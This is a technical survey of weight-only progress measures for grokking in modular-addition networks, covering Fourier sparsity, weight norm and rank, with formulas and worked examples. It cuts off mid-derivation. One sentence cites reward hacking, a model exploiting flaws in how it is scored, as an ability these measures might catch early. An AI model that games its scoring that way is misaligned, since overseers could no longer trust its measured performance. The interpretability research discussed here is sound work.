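# Weight-only progress measures for grokking in modular arithmetic networks

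## Delayed generalization on modular addition and the circuit behind it

Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a neural network has fitted its training data. Small networks that learn modular arithmetic show it most clearly. Such a network gets every training example right early on, but only starts to get other examples right thousands of steps later. Its weights keep changing in between. Researchers have proposed three changes in the weights as signs that a general solution is forming during this period: the embedding (the table of vectors that represents the input numbers) becomes sparse when rewritten as a sum of waves, the overall size of the weights falls, and the matrices at the network's input and output ends come to use fewer independent directions. All three can be measured from the weights without running the network. Whether they are good signs depends largely on what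 the general solution is, so this section describes that solution first.

### The discovery

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported the effect. They trained small transformers, the architecture behind language models, to fill in the missing entries of operation tables. The simplest table uses addition modulo a prime $p$, which adds $a$ and $b$ and keeps the remainder after dividing by $p$, as a clock does with 12. The whole task consists of one equation for each of the $p^2$ ordered pairs $(a,b)$, or 9,409 equations when $p = 97$. They trained the networks on a random fraction of the equations and tested them on the rest. Each number enters as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't indicate that 5 comes after 4, or even that the symbols are numbers.

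In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. Test loss, which penalizes confident wrong answers, rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, so by this standard measure the network was getting worse for most of the time it took to start generalizing. They deliberately made this an extreme case by switching off weight decay, described below, to show how late generalization can come.

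The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network trains on. For a harder operation, the composition of permutations of five objects, removing one percentage point of data when the training set was about 25–30% of the table raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, training and validation accuracy rise more or less together. Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition and found the numbers arranged around something like a circle, visible when they joined each number to the one 8 places on. They presented this as a curiosity, but the circle turned out to reflect how the network does the addition.

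### The standard network

The reference setup comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They set $p = 113$, which gives 12,769 pairs, and trained on 30% of them, roughly 3,800. The input is a sequence of three symbols, $a$, $b$ and "=", and it passes through a transformer with a single layer:

- The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each number into a vector of 128 entries.
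- Four attention heads move information about $a$ and $b$ to the position of the "=" sign. Each head takes a weighted mixture of the two vectors, and the weights of the mixture themselves depend on $a$ and $b$.
- An MLP (a plain block of 512 hidden neurons) takes weighted sums of the result and sets the negative ones to zero.
- The unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into 113 scores, or logits, one for each possible answer. The highest score is the prediction.

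The connection that bypasses the MLP hardly matters in the trained network, so Nanda and colleagues multiply the unembedding by the MLP's output matrix to get a neuron-logit map, $W_L = W_U W_{out}$, which converts neuron activations directly into answer scores.

Training runs for 40,000 steps with the AdamW optimizer, using the whole training set at every step. Besides following the gradient of the loss, AdamW applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step regardless of the data. At the standard settings (learning rate 0.001, decay 1), decay multiplies each weight by 0.999 per step, so a weight halves in about 700 steps if the gradient of the loss does not counteract the decay. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the whole process as an interplay of loss minimization and weight decay. Once the network has fitted its training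 data, the gradient of the loss becomes small and decay has more influence on the weights.

Nanda and colleagues' networks reached nearly 100% test accuracy after about 10,000 steps. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained 30 copies of almost the same transformer, with $p = 97$, differing only in their random seed. Every copy reached 99% training accuracy (the memorization step) within 250 steps. The grokking onset, which they define as 95% test accuracy, ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000 in 29 copies, and the other copy had not reached it when training stopped at step 25,000. So the time a network takes to memorize barely predicts when it will generalize, and the onset in one run is a poor predictor of the onset in another.

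Delayed generalization also depends on the training setup. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, it appears when the network trains on 30–50% of the pairs. At 60% or more, the network generalizes immediately, and at 10% or 20% it does not generalize within 40,000 steps. Without weight decay or some substitute for it, their transformer memorizes the training pairs but does not generalize. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained over a thousand small models on a simpler task and report that more decay makes training and test loss fall together, while too much prevents learning altogether. Some networks, however, grok without weight decay. Power and colleagues' division run did, as did a one-hidden-layer network that Mehendale and Chopra trained on squared error, which grokked at around step 12,700.

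Neel Nanda called grokking "a fragile and transitionary state" when looking back on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), an earlier write-up with Tom Lieberum. Grokking may be even more fragile than that suggests, since changing the order of floating-point additions flips the outcome for a sixth of random seeds in the 12,000-parameter model of *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026). This sensitivity makes grokking harder to predict, but it also produces runs that look alike and end differently, which any proposed warning sign has to tell apart.

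### Numbers as waves

The general solution is easiest to see in the discrete Fourier basis. Take any quantity that depends on a number from 0 to $p-1$, for instance one entry of the embedding vector. Written out, it is a list of $p$ values. The obvious way to describe the list is value by value. The Fourier way is to write it as a sum of waves: one constant, plus a cosine and a sine

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k x}{p}\right), \quad \sin\left(\frac{2\pi k x}{p}\right)$$

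for each frequency $k = 1, 2, \ldots, (p-1)/2$. The frequency is the number of full cycles the wave makes as $x$ runs from 0 round to $p$. For $p = 7$ there are three frequencies, so one constant and six waves, seven ingredients for seven values. For $p = 113$ there are 56 frequencies. The waves are orthogonal (the product of any two different ones sums to zero over the $p$ numbers), so every list has exactly one recipe. As Nanda and Lieberum stress, this is only a change of basis, and nothing is lost or added.

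Different lists look simple when written as waves. A smooth cycle needs one or two waves. A lookup-table entry, such as the list for $p = 7$ that is 1 at $x = 0$ and 0 everywhere else, needs the constant and equal amounts of all three cosines. Storing isolated facts therefore spreads weight over the whole spectrum, while a rule that follows the cyclic order of the numbers can use only a few frequencies.

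### The algorithm

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the trained transformer and found that it adds numbers as rotations around a circle. For a given frequency $k$, each number $a$ corresponds to the point at angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Adding $p$ to a sum rotates the point by a whole number of turns, so sums that are equal modulo $p$ land on the same point.

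The embedding supplies the coordinates of the points: $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$. This part is cheap, because an embedding is a free table and can hold any values at all. The attention heads and the MLP then multiply these coordinates together, which is the hard part for a network built mostly out of sums, and the products combine by the school identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
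$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

Finally the neuron-logit map gives each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

For a fixed $c$, the factors $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants, so a single matrix can do this step. The cosine of $w(a+b-c)$ reaches its maximum of 1 when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $p$, which means $c$ is the right answer.

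Take $p = 7$, $a = 3$, $b = 5$. The right answer is 1, since $8 = 7 + 1$. With $k = 1$ the angle per unit is $360/7 \approx 51.4$ degrees. The number 3 has coordinates $(-0.901, 0.434)$ and the number 5 has $(-0.223, -0.975)$. The first identity gives $0.201 + 0.423 = 0.624$ and the second gives $-0.097 + 0.878 = 0.782$ (up to rounding), which are the coordinates of the point at 51.4 degrees, where the number 1 sits. The scores of all seven candidates follow, for this frequency, for $k = 2$, and for the two added together:

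| Candidate answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| $k = 2$ | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer already scores highest, but it leads its neighbours 0 and 2 by only 0.38. The second frequency has its highest wrong scores at 4 and 5 instead, so when the two are added, the errors partly cancel while the peaks add up, and the lead grows to 1.60. Doubling the first wave would have raised the lead only to 0.75. With the third frequency added, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores exactly −0.5.

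With $p = 113$ the near misses are much worse. For any single frequency, some wrong answer scores $\cos(2\pi/113) = 0.998$. At frequency 14 it is the answer 8 places from the right one. Frequency 35 gives that answer −0.990, so the two scores nearly cancel. Both frequencies still give high scores 16 places away (0.994 and 0.961), but frequency 52 is clearly negative there. Pearce and colleagues say networks combine several frequencies instead of amplifying one because the training loss rewards a wide lead over wrong answers and weight decay penalizes large weights.

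The main network of Nanda and colleagues uses five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in its answer scores. Deleting the key frequencies from the scores reduces performance to chance, whereas deleting everything else lowers the loss by 70%. The second result makes it unlikely that the waves are a by-product of some other computation. Four more networks with different seeds used the same algorithm, each with a different set of three or four frequencies. Nobody can predict which frequencies a run will use, but they are easy to find afterwards, even without data. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) ranks them by their power in the first layer's weights, then checks the ranking by keeping or removing the top ones and measuring test accuracy.

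### What a progress measure has to do

If the circuit (the part of the weights that carries out this computation) grew gradually while test accuracy stayed flat, some quantity should track that growth. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "progress measure" for a single quantity, computed from the state of training, that predicts how much longer the network needs to train, even while its loss curve is flat. Nanda and colleagues require measures that "precede and are causally linked to" the sudden change. This requirement is stricter because a quantity can predict an event without contributing to it.

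The two main measures from Nanda and colleagues are not weight-only. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies remain in its scores, and excluded loss is its training loss when those frequencies are removed. Computing either one requires examples with known answers and the list of key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues identified those frequencies from the finished network, so the measures can be used to explain a run only after it ends.

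Weight-only measures have almost no practical advantage on modular addition, because all 12,769 pairs can be run through the network in one pass to test generalization directly. They are more useful for networks that may be acquiring an ability nobody has thought to test. Nanda and colleagues had such cases in mind, citing abilities that appear abruptly as models grow, including reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its designers score it. Modular addition is a good place to check these measures because the circuit is known. The three candidates are not equally easy to apply to other networks, though. Fourier sparsity requires knowing beforehand that waves are the right basis, an objection *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) raises against an earlier theoretical analysis. Norm and rank don't require this assumption, but for the same reason they are less closely tied to this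 particular circuit.

A useful progress measure has to signal grokking before it happens. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) frames the question as whether a change inside the model, measured from saved training checkpoints, appears before test performance improves. The natural way to quantify this is lead time, the number of training steps between the signal and the onset of grokking. Onset times vary so widely that establishing a lead time takes many runs.

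A useful measure must do more than change before grokking begins, since even the step count does that. It must also stay constant, or at least behave differently, in networks that only memorize. The weight norm may not meet this requirement, because weight decay acts on every weight in both kinds of network. Mehendale and Chopra obtained memorizing networks in two ways, by shuffling the answers so that there was no rule to find and by setting weight decay too low for the networks to generalize in the time allowed. The shuffled networks are the cleaner control, since a network with weak decay might generalize if trained longer.

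The last test is whether the measure is causally connected to grokking. As Mehendale and Chopra point out, timing without interventions cannot show cause, however many runs are used. Testing for cause means forcing the norm down, capping the rank, or building the waves into the embedding from the start, then seeing whether the onset of grokking moves. A measure that fails this test could still serve as a warning if it is early and specific. Conversely, a quantity may help cause grokking but be useless as a warning because it changes the same way in networks that never grok.

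## How sparsity, norm and rank are computed from the weights

All three measures start from the sum of the squared weights. The norm is the square root of that sum. Fourier sparsity depends on how the sum is divided among sine and cosine waves, and rank depends on how it is divided among the weight matrix's singular directions. Researchers use several formulas for these measures, often under the same name, so values from two studies can differ even when the weights are identical.

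### Fourier sparsity

The embedding matrix $W_E$ holds one vector per input number. Read the other way, each of its 128 rows is a list of $p$ values, one per number. The recipe of Nanda and colleagues has three steps:

1. Write every row as a sum of waves. Row $j$ then has a cosine coefficient $a_{jk}$ and a sine coefficient $b_{jk}$ for each frequency $k$.
2. Combine the rows into one number per frequency, the power $P_k = \sum_j (a_{jk}^2 + b_{jk}^2)$. Its square root is the norm of that frequency.
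3. Score how unevenly the $(p-1)/2$ values are spread.

Step 2 merges cosine and sine because the split between them depends only on the wave's phase. If each wave has length 1, the powers (including that of the constant term) add up to the sum of squared weights in $W_E$.

In Nanda and colleagues' main network, the recipe gives 56 values for $W_E$, six of which are clearly above zero. The later layers use only five of those six frequencies, so the embedding's spectrum is close but not identical to the circuit's. Nanda and colleagues also apply the recipe to the neuron-logit map $W_L$, with waves over the possible answers and the sum over hidden neurons, and only the five key frequencies stand out. The raw weights need not become sparse, since a pure cosine has hardly any entries near zero.

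The simplest score is the share of power in the top few frequencies. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, about four of the 48 frequencies hold 90% of the embedding's power. This score is easy to interpret, but researchers have to choose the number of frequencies or the cutoff. It uses only the current weights if they rank the frequencies again at each checkpoint, but not if they take the ranking from the finished network.

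The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth, avoids the cutoff. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen sparsity scores against six requirements, and only the Gini coefficient met them all. Moving size from a large component to a small one must lower the score, for instance, while multiplying every component by the same number, or listing every component twice, must leave it unchanged. For $N$ components sorted from smallest to largest, $c_{(1)} \le \dots \le c_{(N)}$, the formula is

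$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(i)}}{\sum_j c_j}\cdot\frac{N - i + \tfrac12}{N}.$$

When $p = 7$ there are three frequencies. If their shares of the power are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the formula multiplies the sorted shares by 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, which gives $0.083 + 0.050 + 0.133 = 0.267$, so $G = 1 - 2 \times 0.267 = 0.47$. The norms are proportional to the square roots of the power shares, which are 0.316, 0.316 and 0.894. Their shares of the total norm are 0.207, 0.207 and 0.586, and the same calculation gives $G = 0.25$.

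Nanda and colleagues compute the Gini coefficient on norms, while Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, compute it on powers after removing the constant term. The same matrix can therefore score 0.25 in one study and 0.47 in the other. The two versions agree when all frequencies have equal norms, or when a few have equal norms and the rest are zero. They disagree between these extremes, including while a network's circuit is forming, so a threshold from one study can't be used in the other.

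$G$ also depends on the modulus $p$. If $K$ frequencies share the power equally and the other $N - K$ have none, the formula reduces to $G = 1 - K/N$. With five equal frequencies, $G$ is 0.91 when $p = 113$ but only 0.55 when $p = 23$, because $N$ is then only 11.

### The inverse participation ratio

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, introduced another score for the same purpose, the inverse participation ratio (IPR), which physicists use to measure how localized a wave is. For a list of weights with Fourier components $\hat w_f$, scaled so that their squares add up to 1,

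$$\text{IPR} = \sum_f |\hat w_f|^4 .$$

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is the sum of the squares of each component's share of the total power. If $K$ components share the power equally, the IPR is $1/K$, whatever the modulus. Power shares of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give an IPR of $0.01 + 0.01 + 0.64 = 0.66$.

The difficulty is what counts as a component. Mehendale and Chopra, who use the standard complex Fourier transform, report that a neuron tuned to a single frequency has an IPR of 1/2 and that unstructured weights have about 0.02–0.03. The value is 1/2 and not 1 because the complex transform builds a real wave from two rotations in opposite directions:

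$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k x}{p} + \varphi\right) = \tfrac12 e^{i\varphi} e^{2\pi i k x/p} + \tfrac12 e^{-i\varphi} e^{-2\pi i k x/p}.$$

The second rotation has frequency $-k$, which on $p$ points is the same as $p-k$. The wave therefore appears twice in the transform, at $k$ and at $p-k$, with half the power at each, so the squared shares of power sum to $(1/2)^2 + (1/2)^2 = 1/2$.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* uses separate real cosines and sines instead. A pure cosine or sine then has an IPR of 1, a wave with a phase halfway between them has an IPR of 1/2, and the average over all phases is 3/4. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives the IPR of its exact periodic solution as 1, the value obtained by merging cosine and sine into one component per frequency. So a network whose neurons each contain a single frequency can have an average IPR of 0.5, about 0.75 or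 1, depending on the convention, and an IPR of 0.5 can mean one frequency or two equal ones. The Gini coefficient avoids this ambiguity because listing every frequency twice leaves it unchanged.

More importantly, most studies compute the IPR for each neuron and then average, whereas the recipe above pools all the rows first. Gromov scores each neuron's input weights. *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) averages three IPRs per neuron, one for the weights from each of the two input numbers and one for the weights to the answers. A high average means that each neuron's weights are concentrated on one frequency, but that frequency may differ between neurons. In Mehendale and Chopra's one-hidden-layer network, the average IPR ends at 0.46, close to its maximum of 0.5, yet 99% of the power is spread over 45 of the 48 frequencies. This network would have a low Gini coefficient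 on the pooled spectrum even though it has fully generalized.

The 128 rows of a transformer's embedding are not neurons. A row that mixes five frequencies equally has an IPR of only 0.1 in the complex convention, even if the whole embedding uses just those five. Rotating the embedding space would change every row's IPR but not the pooled spectrum. The later layers could undo such a rotation, so the pooled score is the better choice for an embedding. It makes more sense to score neurons one at a time, because each applies its own nonlinearity.

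Doshi and colleagues have good evidence that the per-neuron IPR distinguishes neurons that support the general rule from neurons that support memorization. They trained a one-hidden-layer network on half of an addition table after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without regularization, the network both learned the rule and memorized the wrong answers, and its neurons split into a high-IPR group and a low-IPR group. When they deleted neurons starting with the lowest IPR, the network stopped giving the memorized wrong answers while test accuracy stayed high. Starting with the highest IPR instead lowered test accuracy, and the network kept giving the wrong answers.

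The average over neurons can still mislead because a neuron with tiny weights counts as much as one with large weights. Doshi and colleagues saw a similar problem when they added batch normalization, a layer that gives each neuron's output an adjustable multiplier. The low-IPR neurons remained, so the spread of IPR values barely changed, but the network learned small multipliers for those neurons, so they had little effect on its output.

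Similar scores include Fourier Frequency Density and Fourier Coefficient Ratio, which researchers have applied to operations other than addition.

### Weight norm

The norm is the easiest of the three to compute. For a single matrix, it is the square root of the sum of the squared entries (the Frobenius norm, $\|W\|_F$). Truong and colleagues combine the three matrices of their network, the embedding $E$ and two further layers, into a total norm:

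$$\|W\| = \sqrt{\|E\|_F^2 + \|W_1\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2}.$$

Nanda and colleagues plot the sum of squared weights, which is the square of the norm. The two always rise and fall together, but halving the norm cuts the sum of squares by 75%, so their curves look different. Gromov tracks each matrix separately, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* averages the norms of individual neurons' weight vectors.

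A total norm grows with the number of weights, so it is hard to compare between networks of different sizes. The root-mean-square norm divides it by the square root of the number of weights, which gives the size of a typical weight. Truong and colleagues' network for $p = 59$ has 88,192 weights in its three matrices, so a total norm of 55 corresponds to a typical weight of about 0.19.

In that same network, the embedding has fewer than 9% of the weights and the middle matrix has almost three quarters, so the total norm mostly reflects the middle matrix unless the embedding's weights are much larger than the rest. Fourier sparsity is usually measured on the embedding. When a study finds that the norm and the sparsity change at different times, this difference may be part of the reason. The total norm can also stay flat while one matrix's norm shrinks and another's grows, so it helps to report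 the norms separately. In networks with LayerNorm, a step that rescales internal vectors to a standard size, the total norm is even less informative because the scale of some matrices stops affecting the output.

### Rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. The singular value decomposition expresses any matrix as a sum of pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the strengths of these pieces, and their squares add up to the squared Frobenius norm. The exact rank is the number of singular values above zero.

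Exact rank is not a useful measure during training because a tiny change to a matrix can change its rank (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024, *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*). A trained matrix with ten strong directions and slight noise in all the others therefore has full rank. The alternatives weight each direction by its strength.

Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, after scaling them to add up to 1:

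$$\text{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_i s_i \ln s_i\right), \qquad s_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

If $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is $k$. Mehendale and Chopra compute it from the unsquared singular values. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, squares them first, so that $s_i = \sigma_i^2/\sum_j \sigma_j^2$, and also calls the result effective rank.

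Stable rank compares the whole matrix with its strongest direction:

$$\text{sr} = \frac{\|W\|_F^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

It always lies between 1 and the exact rank. Ipsen and Saibaba note that some researchers also call this quantity effective rank, so that name can refer to three different formulas.

Mehendale and Chopra also count how many of the largest singular values are needed for their squares to add up to 99% of the sum of all squared singular values. This count is easy to picture, but it changes only in whole numbers and depends on the cutoff.

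Take a matrix with singular values 3, 3, 1 and 1. The plain shares are 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8, their entropy is 1.255, and $e^{1.255} = 3.51$. The squared shares are 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, which give 2.77. The stable rank is $20/9 = 2.22$. The top two directions hold 90% of the sum of squares and the top three hold 95%, so reaching 99% takes all four. The table adds three variations:

| Singular values | Norm | Effective rank (plain) | Effective rank (squared) | Stable rank | Directions for 99% |
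|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 1, 1 | 4.47 | 3.51 | 2.77 | 2.22 | 4 |
| 3, 3, 0, 0 (weak directions removed) | 4.24 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 6, 3, 1, 1 (strongest direction doubled) | 6.86 | 3.07 | 1.98 | 1.31 | 4 |
| 6, 6, 2, 2 (everything doubled) | 8.94 | 3.51 | 2.77 | 2.22 | 4 |

For any matrix, the stable rank is never higher than the squared effective rank, which is never higher than the plain effective rank. For example, if each singular value is half the one before, a large matrix has full rank, but its plain effective rank is about 4, its squared effective rank about 2.1 and its stable rank about 1.3.

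The scores also respond to different changes in the weights. Removing the two weak directions lowers the plain effective rank by 43% but the stable rank by only 10%, so the plain effective rank is better suited to detecting the disappearance of many weak memorizing directions. Doubling the strongest direction lowers the stable rank by 41% and the plain effective rank by 13%. The choice of score can matter in practice too. In Truong's measurements on modular addition, the embedding's squared effective rank at the grokking onset (90% test accuracy) was 2.5–2.6 times its value much later, while its stable rank was only 1.4–1.7 times its later value.

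The effective rank of a weight matrix can fall even if the network hasn't dropped any directions. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, long after Mehendale and Chopra's one-hidden-layer network had generalized, the effective rank of its input matrix fell from 114 to 104 while the matrix's norm rose by 45%. The largest singular value roughly doubled, and the smaller half of the singular values stayed about the same.

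Effective rank starts below its maximum because the singular values of a random matrix are unequal by chance. This same input matrix has a maximum effective rank of 128 and began training at 114.6.

### How the measures constrain one another

Fourier sparsity limits rank. If an embedding contains only $K$ frequencies, every row is a linear combination of the same $K$ cosines and $K$ sines, so the rank is at most $2K$ (or $2K+1$ with a constant term). Nanda and colleagues' neuron-logit map nearly has this structure. When they rebuilt it from the ten cosines and sines of its five key frequencies, the residual had less than 0.55% of the full map's norm.

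The limit applies only when the matrix as a whole uses few frequencies, which a high average IPR over neurons does not guarantee. Mehendale and Chopra's one-hidden-layer network has a nearly perfect average IPR, but it uses 45 frequencies and has an effective rank of about 105 out of 128. Its first layer also has separate weights for the two input numbers, so each frequency takes up four directions instead of two.

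A low-rank embedding, however, does not necessarily use few frequencies. For example, an embedding could give the number 0 a nonzero vector and every other number the zero vector. Its rank would be 1, the lowest possible for a nonzero matrix. But only the entry for 0 in each row could be nonzero, as in a lookup table, so the embedding would spread evenly over all the frequencies and have a Gini coefficient of 0. The rank should fall as a Fourier circuit forms, but many other simple structures would also lower it.

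Relabeling the input numbers at random separates sparsity from norm and rank. The relabeling reorders the columns of $W_E$, which is a special case of multiplying by an orthogonal matrix. Ipsen and Saibaba state that such a multiplication leaves the Frobenius norm and the largest singular value unchanged. It also leaves every other singular value unchanged, so all the rank scores stay the same. Sparsity falls, because a wave that had all its power at one frequency has, on average, an equal share at every frequency after the shuffle. For an embedding with five equally strong frequencies at $p = 113$, the Gini coefficient on powers would fall from 0.91 to roughly 0.2.

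A few relabellings preserve sparsity. Multiplying every number by a fixed non-zero number modulo $p$, or adding a fixed number modulo $p$, turns each wave into another single wave. For $p = 7$, these operations and their combinations give only 42 of the 5,040 possible relabellings, so an arbitrary order of the numbers will almost never preserve sparsity.

Norm and rank depend only on the weights, but Fourier sparsity also depends on the analyst putting the numbers in the right order, which the network is never given. For addition this is numerical order, but other operations may need a different order or a different set of basis functions. The singular value decomposition derives its directions from the matrix itself, but it doesn't show what those directions represent.

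Multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes the norm but not the sparsity or rank scores. It may not affect accuracy either. Mehendale and Chopra's one-hidden-layer network can make the same predictions at any positive norm. Its neurons square their inputs, so doubling every weight multiplies every output by eight, and the highest output stays the highest.

Weight decay on its own shrinks all weights in the same proportion, so it can lower the norm but cannot make a matrix sparser or reduce its effective rank. Both require the weights to change by different proportions, and in these networks the gradient of the loss causes this. If the gradient maintains a few waves while decay shrinks everything else, sparsity rises and the norm and rank fall. The three measures therefore often change together in ordinary runs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three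 independent measures would be.

### Measures that need data

Everything so far can be computed from the stored parameters alone, including $W_L$, which is a product of two weight matrices. Restricted and excluded loss aren't weight-only measures, since both compare the network's answer scores with known answers.

Measures computed from activations also need inputs, though not always the correct answers. They are easy to confuse with weight-only measures because the formulas can be identical. For example, rank can be computed for a weight matrix or a matrix of neuron activations, but only the rank of the activation matrix depends on the inputs.

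Running the network can reveal structure that the embedding does not show. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* reports that its small models, with internal vectors of only 16 entries, do not develop clean waves in their embeddings. It instead computes the score of the correct answer for every input pair and measures how much the two-dimensional spectrum of those scores concentrates on one frequency. Across 42 networks for each modulus, this concentration correlated with test accuracy at 0.37 for modulus 7 and 0.65 for modulus 10. The correlation for modulus 7 is weak, and its interval almost reaches zero. Still, a low sparsity score for an embedding evidently does not rule out a periodic solution in the network as a whole.

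Truncation tests are easy to mistake for weight-only measures because they also produce a number of directions, but they require running the network on test inputs. Mehendale and Chopra keep only the $k$ strongest directions of a weight matrix and find the smallest $k$ that preserves 99% of the network's test accuracy. A stricter version finds the smallest $k$ that keeps the outputs within 10% of the originals. In their one-hidden-layer network, the count based on accuracy fell from about 110 to 65 between steps 12,500 and 20,000, while the count based on outputs stayed at about 122 and the effective rank of the matrix fell only from 115.9 to 114.4. The accuracy-based count fell because the margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one, had grown. The network could therefore lose more directions before any prediction changed, even though its outputs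 still depended on nearly all of them.

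## Theory: why the generalizing solution should have sparse, small and low-rank weights

In most theories of grokking, weight decay causes the changes in the weights after memorization, and the solution it penalizes least is also the one that generalizes. If so, the generalizing circuit should have a lower norm, a sparser spectrum and perhaps a lower rank. Each part of this argument has been proved only for networks simpler than the standard transformer, and the parts give different predictions for when the norm should fall.

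### Circuits that need less weight

The standard transformer trains on cross-entropy loss, which never reaches zero. Even when every training answer is right, scaling up the output scores makes the predictions more confident and lowers the loss further. Larger scores need larger weights, but weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that this balance favours efficient circuits, which produce large scores from a small weight norm. A memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit can fit the training data equally well. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient, strengthening it and weakening the memorizing one lowers the total of loss and weight penalty.

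They illustrated this with a toy model containing two fixed lookup tables. One table has the right answer for every pair and the other only for the training pairs, and training adjusts just their strengths, $w_G$ and $w_M$. In a simple network with $\kappa$ layers, multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^\kappa$. A table at strength $w$ therefore needs a norm of $P w^{1/\kappa}$, where $P$ is its norm at strength 1. If the two tables use separate weights, their squared norms add up to

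$$P_G^2\, w_G^{2/\kappa} + P_M^2\, w_M^{2/\kappa}.$$

Suppose the memorizing table needs twice the norm, so $P_M = 2P_G$. With $\kappa = 1$, the weight decay penalty for a given total score is smallest when the general table is four times as strong as the memorizing one. With $\kappa = 3$, any mixture has a larger penalty than the general table alone, and an even split has 3.15 times the penalty. So weight decay may only weaken memorization or may remove it entirely, depending on the architecture.

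The toy model groks only if the general table is more efficient than the other table and also strengthens more slowly. When Varma and colleagues made both tables equally fast to learn, test loss fell together with training loss. Test loss never fell when they made the general table less efficient.

A general circuit should need a smaller weight norm than a memorizing one to produce the same scores, because a memorizing circuit has to store every new training example, whereas a general circuit already gives the right answer. Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. They trained memorizing networks on random answers. For general networks, they trained on large parts of the addition table and kept the networks in which the waves accounted for over 95% of the size of the scores. To reach the same score for the correct answer, memorizing networks needed a larger norm the more examples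 they had to fit, while the norm of the general networks did not depend on the amount of data. However, norms varied widely between seeds, and a few memorizing networks needed a smaller norm than general ones.

This implies a critical dataset size, below which memorizing requires a smaller weight norm than generalizing. Varma and colleagues took networks that had generalized on the full table and continued training them on a subset of it. Test accuracy collapsed if the subset was small enough, and the size at which it collapsed did not depend on the strength of weight decay. This is the best evidence for the efficiency account, since the account predicted both results before anyone had reported such an effect.

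They also trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples (12–16% of the table), slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with middling test accuracy, as one would expect if the two circuits were about equally efficient. Nanda and colleagues' networks had more data, 20% of the table, so those that failed to generalize within 40,000 steps probably needed more training. Some of Varma and colleagues' runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully.

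The efficiency account predicts that the total norm falls as the general circuit takes over. It does not explain why that circuit forms slowly, or what it looks like. It also depends on weight decay, but some networks grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may have its own bias toward efficient circuits, which would add to the effect of weight decay.

### Why the cheapest neurons contain one frequency

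A network's margin is the right answer's smallest lead over the best wrong answer across all input pairs. Among networks with the same norm, the most efficient has the largest margin. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) builds on a theorem by Wei and colleagues that connects the margin to training. As the weight penalty approaches zero, the weights that minimize cross-entropy plus the penalty reach the largest margin possible for their norm.

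Morwani and colleagues work out what those weights are for a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. A neuron has a weight $u_a$ for the first number, $v_b$ for the second and $w_c$ for each answer, and adds $(u_a + v_b)^2 w_c$ to the score of answer $c$. Averaged over all pairs and all wrong answers, its contribution to the margin is proportional to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{p-1} \hat u_k\,\hat v_k\,\hat w_{-k},$$

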